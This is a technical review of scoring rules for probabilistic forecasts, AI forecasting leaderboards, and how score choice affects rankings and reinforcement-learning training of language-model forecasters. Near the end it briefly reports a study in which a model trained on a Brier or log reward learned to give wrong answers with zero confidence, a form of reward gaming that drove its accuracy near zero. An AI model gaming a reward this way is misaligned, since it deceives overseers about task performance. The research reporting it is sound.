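A score can be strictly proper and still barely distinguish between very different forecasts. Merkle and Steyvers call such a score "practically non-strict". Their example is beta (30, 90), which puts nearly all its weight on thresholds between about 13% and 37%. A forecaster who always says 50% and one who always says 85% get almost the same score, because users with thresholds in that range would act on either forecast. Beta (0.4, 3.45) has the same weakness at high probabilities. Merkle and Steyvers concede that the crowd's advantage might not shrink so much if evaluators ruled out such scores.

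They recommend choosing a score from the beta family by starting with the relative cost of a false alarm, c = α/(α + β), which is also the average threshold. The costs should be those of the person who will use the forecasts, which the forecaster may see differently.

The evaluator then chooses α + β, which should be larger the more certain they are about c. In both of Merkle and Steyvers' data sets, the choice of α + β made little difference when c was between about 0.2 and 0.8, but it mattered more when c was close to 0 or 1. Merkle and Steyvers suggest trying a few values, and say that sums above about 100 tend to lead to similar conclusions.

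The advice is incomplete, because the Brier and log scores both treat false alarms and misses symmetrically, yet they produced the correlation of 0.15. Merkle and Steyvers checked the ten forecasters with values of α from 0.5 to 100, which excludes the log score (α = 0). Fixing c therefore determines most of the ranking only if the evaluator also limits the weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

Which of the two choices affects the ranking more also depends on the family of scores. Merkle and Steyvers tried two other families, the power and pseudospherical, in which the evaluator sets a baseline probability and a second number, γ. The baseline had more influence in the pseudospherical family, much as c did, but γ had more influence in the power family because only extreme forecasts affect the ranking when γ is high.

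Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge that their method is not foolproof. When in doubt, an evaluator can fix c, simulate forecasts that resemble the real ones, and see how much the conclusions vary. They published software for this.

### Scoring forecasts that change over time

In many tournaments, people can update their forecasts until the question resolves, so the evaluator also has to decide how to combine forecasts from different days. The plain Brier score in this research averages a person's daily losses starting on the day of their first forecast. Someone can therefore improve their score by waiting to forecast until the answer is easier to predict.

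Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, compared several ways to remove this advantage. One fills in each missing day with the average loss of the people who did forecast. Another uses the loss of a 50% forecast. A third, the time-weighted Brier score, also uses the loss of a 50% forecast but gives later days more weight, on the grounds that errors are less excusable once forecasters have more information. In the linear version, day 10 counts ten times as much as day 1.

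Suppose a question is open for ten days, and then the event happens. An early forecaster says 70% for the first eight days and 90% for the last two. A late forecaster gives no forecast for the first eight days, then also says 90% for the last two.

| Score | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Brier | 0.074 | 0.010 |
| Brier, missing days scored as 50% | 0.074 | 0.202 |
| Linear time-weighted Brier | 0.062 | 0.167 |

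The plain Brier score ranks the late forecaster, who never had to forecast when the question was hard, above the early one. The other two scores reverse that order.

Schuler and colleagues applied these scores to the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, with 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. They measured agreement between the scores with regression coefficients, which work much like correlations. The coefficients were 0.63 to 0.69 between the plain Brier score and the scores that account for timing, and 0.94 to 1.00 among the scores that account for timing. They do not report how many places any forecaster gained or lost, but coefficients of 0.63 to 0.69 are low enough to allow large changes in rank.

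The treatment of missing days seems to matter far more than the extra weight on later days. Filling in missing days with 50% and weighting every day equally gave almost the same results as the linear time-weighted score, with a coefficient of 0.99.

The choice of score also affected conclusions about how to improve forecasting. Under the plain Brier score, people who received training in probability or worked in teams did slightly better than others. Under the scores that account for timing, neither group had a detectable advantage. Schuler and colleagues suggest that the time spent on training and team meetings may delay people's forecasts.

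They recommend the linear time-weighted score as the default, partly because it gave the largest advantage to teams of superforecasters, the top 2% of participants. That advantage is weak support for the score, because the superforecasters were chosen by their plain Brier scores in earlier rounds, and a score can favour a group more strongly without measuring skill better.

Decision-makers might also value early accuracy more than late accuracy, which would call for the opposite weights. Schuler and colleagues reply that someone who starts out right and ends up wrong was probably lucky at first. That argument is about identifying skill, so it matters less to a user who has to act early.

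Schuler and colleagues also tested the scores in a simulation in which they knew each forecaster's true ability. The time-weighted scores tracked ability more consistently than the plain Brier score, but the researchers had assumed that better forecasters start earlier and update more often. When they removed the links between ability and these habits, the time-weighted scores lost their advantage.

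## Scores used on public leaderboards of AI forecasters

None of the four main public leaderboards of AI forecasters ranks the same systems under both the Brier score and the log score. Merkle and Steyvers' comparison of ten people therefore has no counterpart for the leading AI systems. Other pairs of measures on the leaderboards, such as Brier scores and betting returns, sometimes put the same systems in different orders.

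| Leaderboard | Main measures | Decision thresholds with the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty | All equal |
| Prophet Arena | Brier score, calibration error and simulated betting returns | All equal for Brier; the market price for returns |
| Metaculus FutureEval | Peer score, based on the log score | Near 0 and 1 |
| Foresight Arena | Brier score, and the market's Brier score minus the system's | All equal |

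### ForecastBench and its difficulty adjustment

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Half of the questions in each round are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are "dataset" questions, generated from sources such as Wikipedia and economic databases. The overall score weights the two types equally.

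ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses as its human benchmark 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. According to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the newest models answered none of those questions, so the institute adjusts the Brier scores for question difficulty.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructs the adjustment for market questions. The leaderboard subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question and averages the differences. It then adds a constant, the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions. On the 57 market questions from the 2024 round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding that month's constant of 0.0769 gave an adjusted score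 of 0.0596.

By July 2026, the best AI systems had about the same overall score as the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from the startup Cassi AI first among the AI entrants. A test of the hypothesis that this system and the superforecasters are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the same test gave 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions.

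### The Brier Index

In March 2026, ForecastBench changed the scale on which it reports scores. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, argued that few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good, and proposed this alternative:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A higher index is better. A perfect forecaster gets 100%, and someone who always says 50% gets 50%. The superforecasters' overall index at the time was 70.6%, which is what a forecaster would get by assigning a probability of 70.6% to the true outcome of every question. It does not mean that 70.6% of their forecasts were right.

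Kučinskas and colleagues originally wrote that the index was strictly proper because it always rises when the Brier score falls. A reader objected that the conclusion did not follow from that reason, and the Forecasting Research Institute agreed and published a correction.

The problem is clearest with a single question. The square root of (p − y)² is the absolute error |p − y|, so the index is 100 × (1 − |p − y|), which rewards exaggeration as absolute error does. If a forecaster believes an event has a 60% chance, the expected index is 52 for an honest report and 60 for a report of 100%.

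The incentive to exaggerate almost disappears when the index covers many questions. Taking the square root of an average favors forecasters whose average varies more, and exaggerating makes it vary more, but an average over many questions varies little. With 100 independent questions that each have a 60% chance of resolving yes, forecasting about 60.1% on each gives the best expected index.

### What the square root does to rankings and trends

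The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score if the square root is taken after all the averaging. The March figures were calculated this way. For example, the best AI systems' overall Brier score of 0.103 became an index of 67.9%.

Converting each question type to an index first and then averaging the two indexes could change the ranking. Here are two invented systems:

| System | Market Brier | Dataset Brier | Average Brier | Average of the two indexes |
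|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.100 | 70.0% |
| Y | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 69.2% |

Y has the better average Brier score, but X has the better average index. The square root is steepest near zero, so the same reduction in Brier score raises the index more when the score is already low. Lowering a Brier score from 0.09 to 0.04 adds 10 points to the index, while lowering it from 0.16 to 0.11 adds only 6.8. Averaging the indexes therefore favours a system that is excellent on one type and mediocre on the other. If one system leads on both types, it has the better average on both measures.

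Taking the square root of each question's score before averaging would be worse, because it would rank forecasters by their mean absolute error, which rewards exaggeration no matter how many questions there are.

The new scale also changed the projected date when AI would match the superforecasters. Kučinskas and colleagues extended a straight line fitted to the best AI scores over time. The line reached the superforecasters' score in March 2027 on the Brier scale (95% interval: February 2026 to January 2028) and in May 2027 on the index (April 2026 to May 2028). The dates differ, even though the forecasts were identical, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. Kučinskas and colleagues had no strong evidence about which scale suits a straight line better. The institute's announcement of likely parity in July 2026 came before both dates.

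### Small differences near 0 and 1

In April 2026, the superforecasters still had a clear lead on market questions, with an index of 80.3% against 75.8% for the best AI system. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, converts these to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* and concludes that the AI's error was about 50% larger.

The size of the gap under the log score would depend heavily on forecasts near 0 and 1, which are common here. Dominus found that about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1. If a system gives a 5% probability to an event with a 1% chance, the error adds 0.0016 to its expected Brier score, which is 8% of the 0.020 gap between the superforecasters and the best AI. The same error adds 0.025 to its expected log score. That is 43% of the 0.058 log score gap there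 would be between a forecaster who always gave 80.3% to the true outcome and one who always gave 75.8%.

The Brier scores alone do not determine which side would win under the log score. These invented forecasters have the same two Brier scores but different patterns of error:

| Pattern | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the truth 80.3% | 0.039 | 0.219 |
| Gives the truth 99.9% on 96.1% of questions and 0.1% on the rest | 0.039 | 0.271 |
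| Always gives the truth 75.8% | 0.059 | 0.277 |
| Gives the truth 97% on 93.8% of questions and 3% on the rest | 0.059 | 0.245 |

If the superforecasters and the AI were both steady, the superforecasters would lead under both scores. If the superforecasters followed the second pattern and the AI the fourth, the AI would lead under the log score despite its worse Brier score, but nothing suggests that the superforecasters were that overconfident.

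No formula can convert ForecastBench's scores to log scores, because they are adjusted for question difficulty and so are not simple averages of squared errors. An evaluator would have to score the individual forecasts again, decide how to cap forecasts of 0 and 1, and adjust the log scores for difficulty. ForecastBench publishes the forecasts but not a log-score ranking, so no one has compared the two rankings.

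### Prophet Arena and betting returns

Prophet Arena, a leaderboard built mainly by researchers at the University of Chicago, does rank models by several measures. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, tested 23 models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sports. All models received the same news summaries and market prices. The results for the five models that the paper highlights, with ranks in brackets, were:

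| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (2) | 0.943 (1) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 (2) | 0.043 (3) | 0.864 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 (3) | 0.041 (1) | 0.909 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 (4) | 0.067 (5) | 0.883 (3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 (5) | 0.060 (4) | 0.805 (5) |

Grok-4 ranks second on the Brier score but fourth on returns, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranks third, first and second on the three measures. The market price has a Brier score of 0.187, better than every model's except GPT-5's, but its calibration error of 0.069 is worse than all five models'.

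The disagreement with calibration error does not involve two proper scores, because calibration error ignores discrimination.

The average betting return is a proper score that puts all its weight on a single threshold for each question, the market price. For each question, the simulation bets $1 on "yes" if the forecast p is at or above the market price q, and $1 on "no" otherwise. A winning "yes" bet returns 1/q and a winning "no" bet returns 1/(1 − q). Compared with always betting on the right side, a mistaken "no" costs 1/q and a mistaken "yes" costs 1/(1 − q). These are the elementary losses for a user whose decision threshold is q, multiplied by 1/(q(1 − q)).

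Like any elementary score, the betting return is not strictly proper, because it depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the market price. One forecaster can therefore have a much worse Brier score than another but a higher return. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60% and a price of 50%. A forecast of 99% has an expected Brier score of 0.39 and an expected return of $1.20 on a $1 bet, compared with 0.25 and $0.80 for a forecast of 49%.

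The multiplier 1/(q(1 − q)) is the log score's weight function, so bets at extreme prices dominate the returns. A mistake costs $2 at a price of 50%, but missing an event priced at 1% costs $100. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes a football match in which o3-mini gave Toronto a 30% chance and the market gave it 11%. Toronto won, and a bet on it paid about nine times the stake. In a set of 100 bets, one such win adds 0.09 to the average return, twice the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-4.

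The returns are noisy as a result. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4's average return runs from 0.81 to 1.01, which includes the averages of GPT-5, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Brier intervals of Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also overlap, so the data do not firmly establish that the two measures would rank this pair differently in the long run.

A different betting rule would amount to a different score. Under the Kelly rule, a bettor stakes a larger share of their money the further the forecast p is from the market price q. In a market without fees, a full Kelly bet multiplies the bettor's money by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiple is the market's log score minus the forecaster's, so ranking forecasters by it on shared questions gives the same order as log score.

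Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, argue against using profit at all, because it also depends on the timing and size of trades and on appetite for risk. They cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which six AI models traded real money for 57 days. The models lost 16% to 30.8% on Kalshi but an average of 1.1% on Polymarket. Prophet Arena's simulation avoids part of this problem because every model bets $1 on every question at the same time.

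One small leaderboard, Crucible (2026), reports Brier scores, log scores and simulated profit. In May 2026 its top agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, had a better Brier score (0.035 against 0.039) and log score (0.115 against 0.130) than the runner-up, but the runner-up made more simulated profit ($42 against $30). The two agents' records cover only 30 and 33 questions, so they are weak evidence about either agent.

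Recent standings on Prophet Arena are harder to establish. Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting* lists the company's own Foresight V3 first, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced.

### Metaculus's AI tournaments

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which AI bots compete with each other and with a team of ten professional human forecasters, the Pros. It ranks the bots by their spot peer score, which uses each entrant's forecast at one fixed moment. On a yes/no question, the score is

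100 × (ln r − average of ln r among the other entrants),

where r is the probability that an entrant gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better. Metaculus describes the peer score as zero-sum and adjusted for difficulty, since an entrant gains only by doing better than the others on the same question. On questions that everyone answers, the peer score gives exactly the same order as the log score, so it also gives the most weight to users with thresholds near 0 and 1.

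The gap between bots and Pros has nearly closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The Pros' lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. If all the questions were yes/no, a lead of 0.26 would mean that the Pros typically gave the correct answer a probability about 0.3% higher in relative terms, such as 70.2% where the bots gave 70%. Individual Pros still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked people and bots together. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot called laertes was in first place on August 20 in the Summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public.

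The way Metaculus combines scores across questions also affects the order. It ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores, not the average, to encourage them to answer more questions. Metaculus gives both figures for spring 2026:

| Bot | Sum | Average | Rank by sum | Rank by average among the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreeneiBot2 | 5,442 | 18.90 | 1 | 1 |
| Preseen-Atlas | 5,293 | 18.25 | 2 | 3 |
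| SynapseSeer | 4,993 | 16.87 | 3 | 4 |
| manticAI | 4,690 | 16.01 | 4 | 6 |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 4,162 | 18.26 | 5 | 2 |
| CumulativeBot | 3,942 | 16.03 | 8 | 5 |

Preseen-Chestnut answered about 228 of the 297 questions and Preseen-Atlas about 290. Two other bots finished 21st and 41st but would have been in the top five by average score. One of them answered only 51 questions. Both rankings use the same scoring formula, so all these differences come from the number of questions answered.

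In the spring results, the Pros did better than the bot team on 64% of the 99 questions both answered, but their average lead was small because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Metaculus has not published a Brier ranking of the same bots. Cassi's system, which led the AI entrants on ForecastBench, came sixth among the Metaculus bots in spring. This is weak evidence about the two scores, because the tournaments had different questions and competitors, and Cassi was updating its system during the year.

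### Foresight Arena and scores relative to the market

Foresight Arena collects AI agents' probabilities on Polymarket questions and records them on a blockchain so that nobody can alter them. It reports the Brier score and an Alpha Score, which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If the market's probability is 60%, the agent's is 80% and the event happens, the Alpha Score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. A positive average means the agent beat the market.

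The Alpha Score cannot change the ranking of agents who answer the same questions, because the market's score is the same for all of them. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench, where rankings by Brier score and by advantage over the market were identical. Among 23 superforecasters who had answered different questions, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.358. Some of them had faced questions on which the market did badly.

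Detecting a small advantage takes many resolved questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that an agent whose forecasts typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points needs about 350 to show a true advantage of 0.02, and about 1,400 to show one of 0.01.

Foresight Arena has a public live leaderboard, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov plan to report its results in a later version of their paper. The ranking in the April 2026 version comes from a simulation that uses names such as "gpt-5-2" as placeholders, so the scores don't come from testing those models. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they report that five set-ups of a Claude model are now forecasting live on the platform.

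### When the questions or the prices change the ranking

Two systems can change order under the same score when the questions change. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,500 Polymarket questions. Claude had the better Brier score overall, 0.192 against 0.234, but Qwen had the better score on the 34 geopolitical questions, 0.149 against 0.229. With so few questions, luck may explain Qwen's lead, but that lead is larger than any difference between the overall scores of the four Claude models in the study, which ranged from 0.183 to 0.192.

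Difficulty adjustment is meant to remove such effects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, which Dominus summarizes, rankings by the adjusted Brier score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.81 for the peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. An evaluator should therefore check whether the systems answered the same questions before interpreting a disagreement between ForecastBench and a leaderboard that uses plain Brier scores.

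The adjustment can also change a published score when the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their advantage over the market stayed at 0.0173. The constant that ForecastBench adds had risen by 37% because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market. Cassi's system had an index of 76.6% in August, so comparing it with the superforecasters' April figure would wrongly rank the superforecasters higher.

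Market prices also complicate comparisons, because ForecastBench shows participants a price from ten days before the forecasts are due. According to the ForecastBench team, as quoted by Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus estimates that anyone who submitted the displayed price unchanged would have had an index of 70.9% in August. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5% without the price and 68.1% with it, so a model with the price can easily outrank a better forecaster without it, and it would have this advantage under the log score too.

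Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market.

Vaticinus Research tried to measure what a system's forecasts add to the price by comparing two statistical models, one that predicts outcomes from the price alone and one that also uses the forecast. Its measure is how much including the forecast improves the log score. Among 130 language-model set-ups in the July 2024 round, this measure had almost no correlation with the Brier score (0.01). GPT-4o, with the price in its prompt, had the best Brier score, 0.100, but its forecasts added nothing to the price (−0.0005). A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked ninth on the Brier score, at 0.133, and added 0.0065.

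Much of that disagreement may be noise. When Vaticinus Research split the questions in half at random, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.18 under the new measure and 0.96 under the Brier score. The new measure also assesses whether a forecast is useful to someone who already knows the price, which a proper score does not. A system that copies the price exactly adds nothing for that person, but it may still be the best choice for someone who has no other forecast.

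## An experiment that trained one model on five different scores

Developers can use a proper score to train a forecaster as well as to grade one. The score serves as the reward in training, so they have to choose which proper score to use. Turtel and colleagues tested how much that choice matters by training the same language model separately on each of five scores.

They started with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and wrote 8,041 yes/no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff. They gave the model each question with summaries of articles published before the forecast date, and used later articles to determine the outcome. They trained the model on 7,076 questions and tested it on the other 965, of which 28.5% resolved yes.

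The five rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores, plus two scores from the beta family. Beta (2, 8) has an average threshold of 20%, and beta (8, 8) puts about 97% of its weight on thresholds between 25% and 75%.

### How a score becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. Turtel and colleagues used a version that compares answers to the same question:

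1. The model answers one question eight times. Its output is partly random, so the reasoning and the final probability vary.
2. A program scores each of the eight probabilities against the known outcome.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the eight from each one. The difference is the forecast's advantage.
4. An update makes the text behind forecasts with a positive advantage more likely, and the text behind the others less likely.

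Suppose the model gives only four forecasts, 5%, 20%, 35% and 50%, and the event happens. The table shows each forecast's advantage divided by that of the 50% forecast, so that the scores are comparable.

| Reward | 5% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta (2, 8) | −1.69 | −0.09 | +0.78 | +1 |
| Log | −1.58 | −0.03 | +0.60 | +1 |
| Brier | −1.15 | −0.28 | +0.43 | +1 |
| Spherical | −0.94 | −0.37 | +0.31 | +1 |
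| Beta (8, 8) | −0.47 | −0.45 | −0.08 | +1 |

All five rewards are highest for the 50% forecast, which is nearest to what happened. But the log and beta (2, 8) rewards mainly discourage the 5% forecast, while beta (8, 8) scores 5% and 20% almost equally badly, because only 0.4% of its weight is on thresholds below 20%.

A single outcome always favours the forecast nearest to it, but this luck averages out over many questions. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) prove in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that subtracting the group's average score does not change which forecast is best in expectation. With eight forecasts, every forecast's expected advantage is 7/8 of its correct value, so the true probability still has the highest expected advantage under any strictly proper score.

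The scores can still produce different forecasting habits, because training stops well short of that ideal. Turtel and colleagues trained the model for only 200 steps, and it uses the same parameters for every question, so a change that improves some forecasts can worsen others. The reward influences which errors training corrects first and which it leaves uncorrected.

### Which model did best under which score

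In the test, each model answered every question five times. The main results are averages over all 4,825 forecasts, and the table gives them as losses.

| Trained on | Brier | Log | Spherical | Beta (2, 8) | Beta (8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.1823 | 0.0996 | 0.1078 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.1835 | 0.0993 | 0.1093 |
| Beta (2, 8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.1859 | 0.1003 | 0.1107 |
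| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.1856 | 0.1017 | 0.1094 |
| Beta (8, 8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.1902 | 0.1093 | 0.1113 |
| No further training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.2097 | 0.1067 | 0.1297 |

The Brier-trained model has the best Brier score and the log-trained model has the best log score. The other four models rank in the same order under both scores. The log-trained model also has the lowest calibration error (0.0434, against 0.0568 for the Brier-trained model), and the Brier-trained model has the best discrimination (an AUC of 0.7511, against 0.7407 for the log-trained model).

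Training on a score did not usually produce the best model under that score. The spherical and beta (2, 8) models each came third on their own scores, and the beta (8, 8) model came fifth on its own score.

The beta (8, 8) model beats the original model on four scores but loses to it on beta (2, 8), which has 56% of its weight on thresholds below 20%. Training therefore made the forecasts worse for at least some users with low thresholds, which get almost no weight in the beta (8, 8) reward. This disagreement is larger than the one between the log and Brier models, and neither the Brier score nor the log score shows it.

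The two leading models differ by 0.0005 on the Brier score. Training on either reward improved the original model's Brier score by about 0.021 (95% interval roughly 0.012 to 0.031), which is about 40 times the difference between the two models. Their log scores differ by 0.0053 per forecast, or about 26 points over all the forecasts. A single forecast can lose up to 6.9 points, so four confident mistakes could account for the whole gap.

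### Bias, information and noise

Turtel and colleagues also split each model's improvement into three parts, using a method that Satopää, Tetlock and two co-authors published in 2021:

- **Bias** is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall.
- **Information** is the variation in the forecasts that tracks what actually happens.
- **Noise** is variation unrelated to the outcome, such as the differences between a model's five answers to one question.

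The method assumes that a hidden variable with a bell-curve distribution underlies each forecast, and it estimates how much each part contributes to the expected Brier score. The table shows the estimated improvements over the original model, as percentages of that model's Brier score. Negative numbers mean that training made the part worse.

| Trained on | Less bias | Less noise | More information | Total |
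|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Beta (2, 8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Beta (8, 8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

The log and Brier models improved by almost the same total amount, mostly by becoming less biased. Beyond that, the log model gained mainly from steadier forecasts and the Brier model from better-informed ones.

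Turtel and colleagues suggest that a noisy model with little bias may suit users who can combine several of its answers, while a steadier model may suit users who act on a single answer. They think extra information may be especially valuable for ranking or prioritizing. Combining answers helped the noisier Brier model more than the log model. When they took the median of each model's five answers, the Brier model beat the log model under all five scores, including the log score (0.5029 against 0.5050). But the Brier model was also slightly ahead on the log score when each model gave only one answer (0.5160 against 0.5170). In that single-answer test, the beta (2, 8) model beat both on the Brier and log scores. The log and Brier models therefore swap places only when the evaluator pools all five answers.

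The two models that gained the most information also wrote the longest answers, so the gain may come from longer reasoning. The Brier model wrote an average of 1,089 tokens (word fragments) per answer and the beta (8, 8) model wrote 2,692, compared with 454 for the log model and 363 for the spherical model. The rewards may have caused the difference in length, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of a score from the effect of more computation.

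### Repeating the training

Chance affects training too, because the model's sampled answers differ from run to run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each:

| | Log-trained: three runs | Mean | Brier-trained: three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 |
| Log score | 0.5096, 0.5099, 0.5184 | 0.5126 | 0.5263, 0.5268, 0.5195 | 0.5242 |
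| Calibration error | 0.0336, 0.0312, 0.0632 | 0.0426 | 0.0732, 0.0589, 0.0645 | 0.0655 |
| AUC | 0.7431, 0.7401, 0.7354 | 0.7395 | 0.7331, 0.7334, 0.7521 | 0.7395 |

On average, the log-trained models did better on both scores, so the reversal disappears. The Brier-trained model's advantage in discrimination also disappears. Brier scores vary by 0.003 to 0.005 between runs with the same reward, which is several times the 0.0005 gap in the main results.

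The log-trained models' advantage on the log score held up better. Each of the three beat all three Brier-trained models, which would happen by chance one time in 20 if the reward made no difference. The three-part split also held up, with the Brier-trained models again having more information but also more noise and bias.

The spherical and beta rewards had only one run each, so chance may explain their places in the ranking. All five rewards also used the same learning rate, even though the log score gives advantages about three to four times as large as the Brier score does in the four-forecast example. Tuning the learning rate for each reward might have changed the results.

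Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that builds AI forecasters and has no obvious stake in which score performs best. They made the questions with the company's proprietary software, so outsiders can't easily rebuild the data set.

### What clipping does to the log score

Turtel and colleagues clipped every probability to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which leaves out users whose thresholds fall outside that range. The log score differs most from the others at those extremes, so the full log score might have produced a bigger difference from the Brier score than the clipped version used in the experiment.

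Clipping the forecast before scoring it keeps the score proper. Forecasts of 0% and 0.1% then receive the same loss whatever the outcome, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting one instead of the other.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same 0.1% floor but applied it only to the probability of the outcome that occurred. The paper proves that this version is not proper, which is also true of the capped log loss in *Forecast-Dojo*. A forecaster who believes an event's probability is below about 0.27% has a lower expected loss from reporting zero than from reporting that belief.

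A tighter limit removes more users. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) capped the loss at 5, which has the same effect on a confident miss as a probability floor of about 0.7%.

### A training step that matters more than the score

The standard form of the training method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Turtel and colleagues left this step out because it interferes with the incentive to be honest.

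Bereket and Leskovec used the log score to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, with and without the division. The model predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, but its accuracy was almost the same. In a simpler simulation, the division pushed every forecast to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed.

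To see why, suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and the model's forecasts cluster around 70%. Under any smooth proper score, a small change in a forecast p changes the loss p/(1 − p) times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. At 70%, that ratio is 7/3. The rewards are therefore more spread out when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks them more, even though these are the rewards that discourage the model from forecasting too high.

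Ye and colleagues derive the probability toward which the division pushes the model. If σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the rewards when the event does and does not happen, and q is the true probability, then with large groups the target is

(q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀).

In the example, the target is 84% instead of 70%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target rises further. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the same for all smooth proper scores, so changing the score does not solve the problem.

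Ye and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model that searches for news before forecasting, on both the Brier and log scores. They tested it on 230 Polymarket events, most with more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier scores run from 0 to 2:

| Reward | Divided by standard deviation? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.542 |
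| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 |

The Brier-trained model did better on both scores, so there is no reversal here either, though Turtel and colleagues' repeated runs gave the opposite order on average. Part of its lead comes from giving fewer unusable answers (3 of 3,188, against 13), which received the worst possible score. Under the log reward, the division worsened the Brier score by 0.092, more than six times the difference in Brier score between the two rewards without the division.

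### Rewards for an answer and a stated confidence

Other researchers train models to answer a question and then state the probability that their answer is correct. The choice of score matters more in this task because the model can influence the event it is forecasting. A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a small model trained only on the Brier or log score did this, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

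*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward of 1 for a correct answer. It proves that, with the Brier score, the model then does best by giving its most probable answer and an honest confidence. The proof extends to other bounded scores if the reward for correctness is large enough, but not to the log score.

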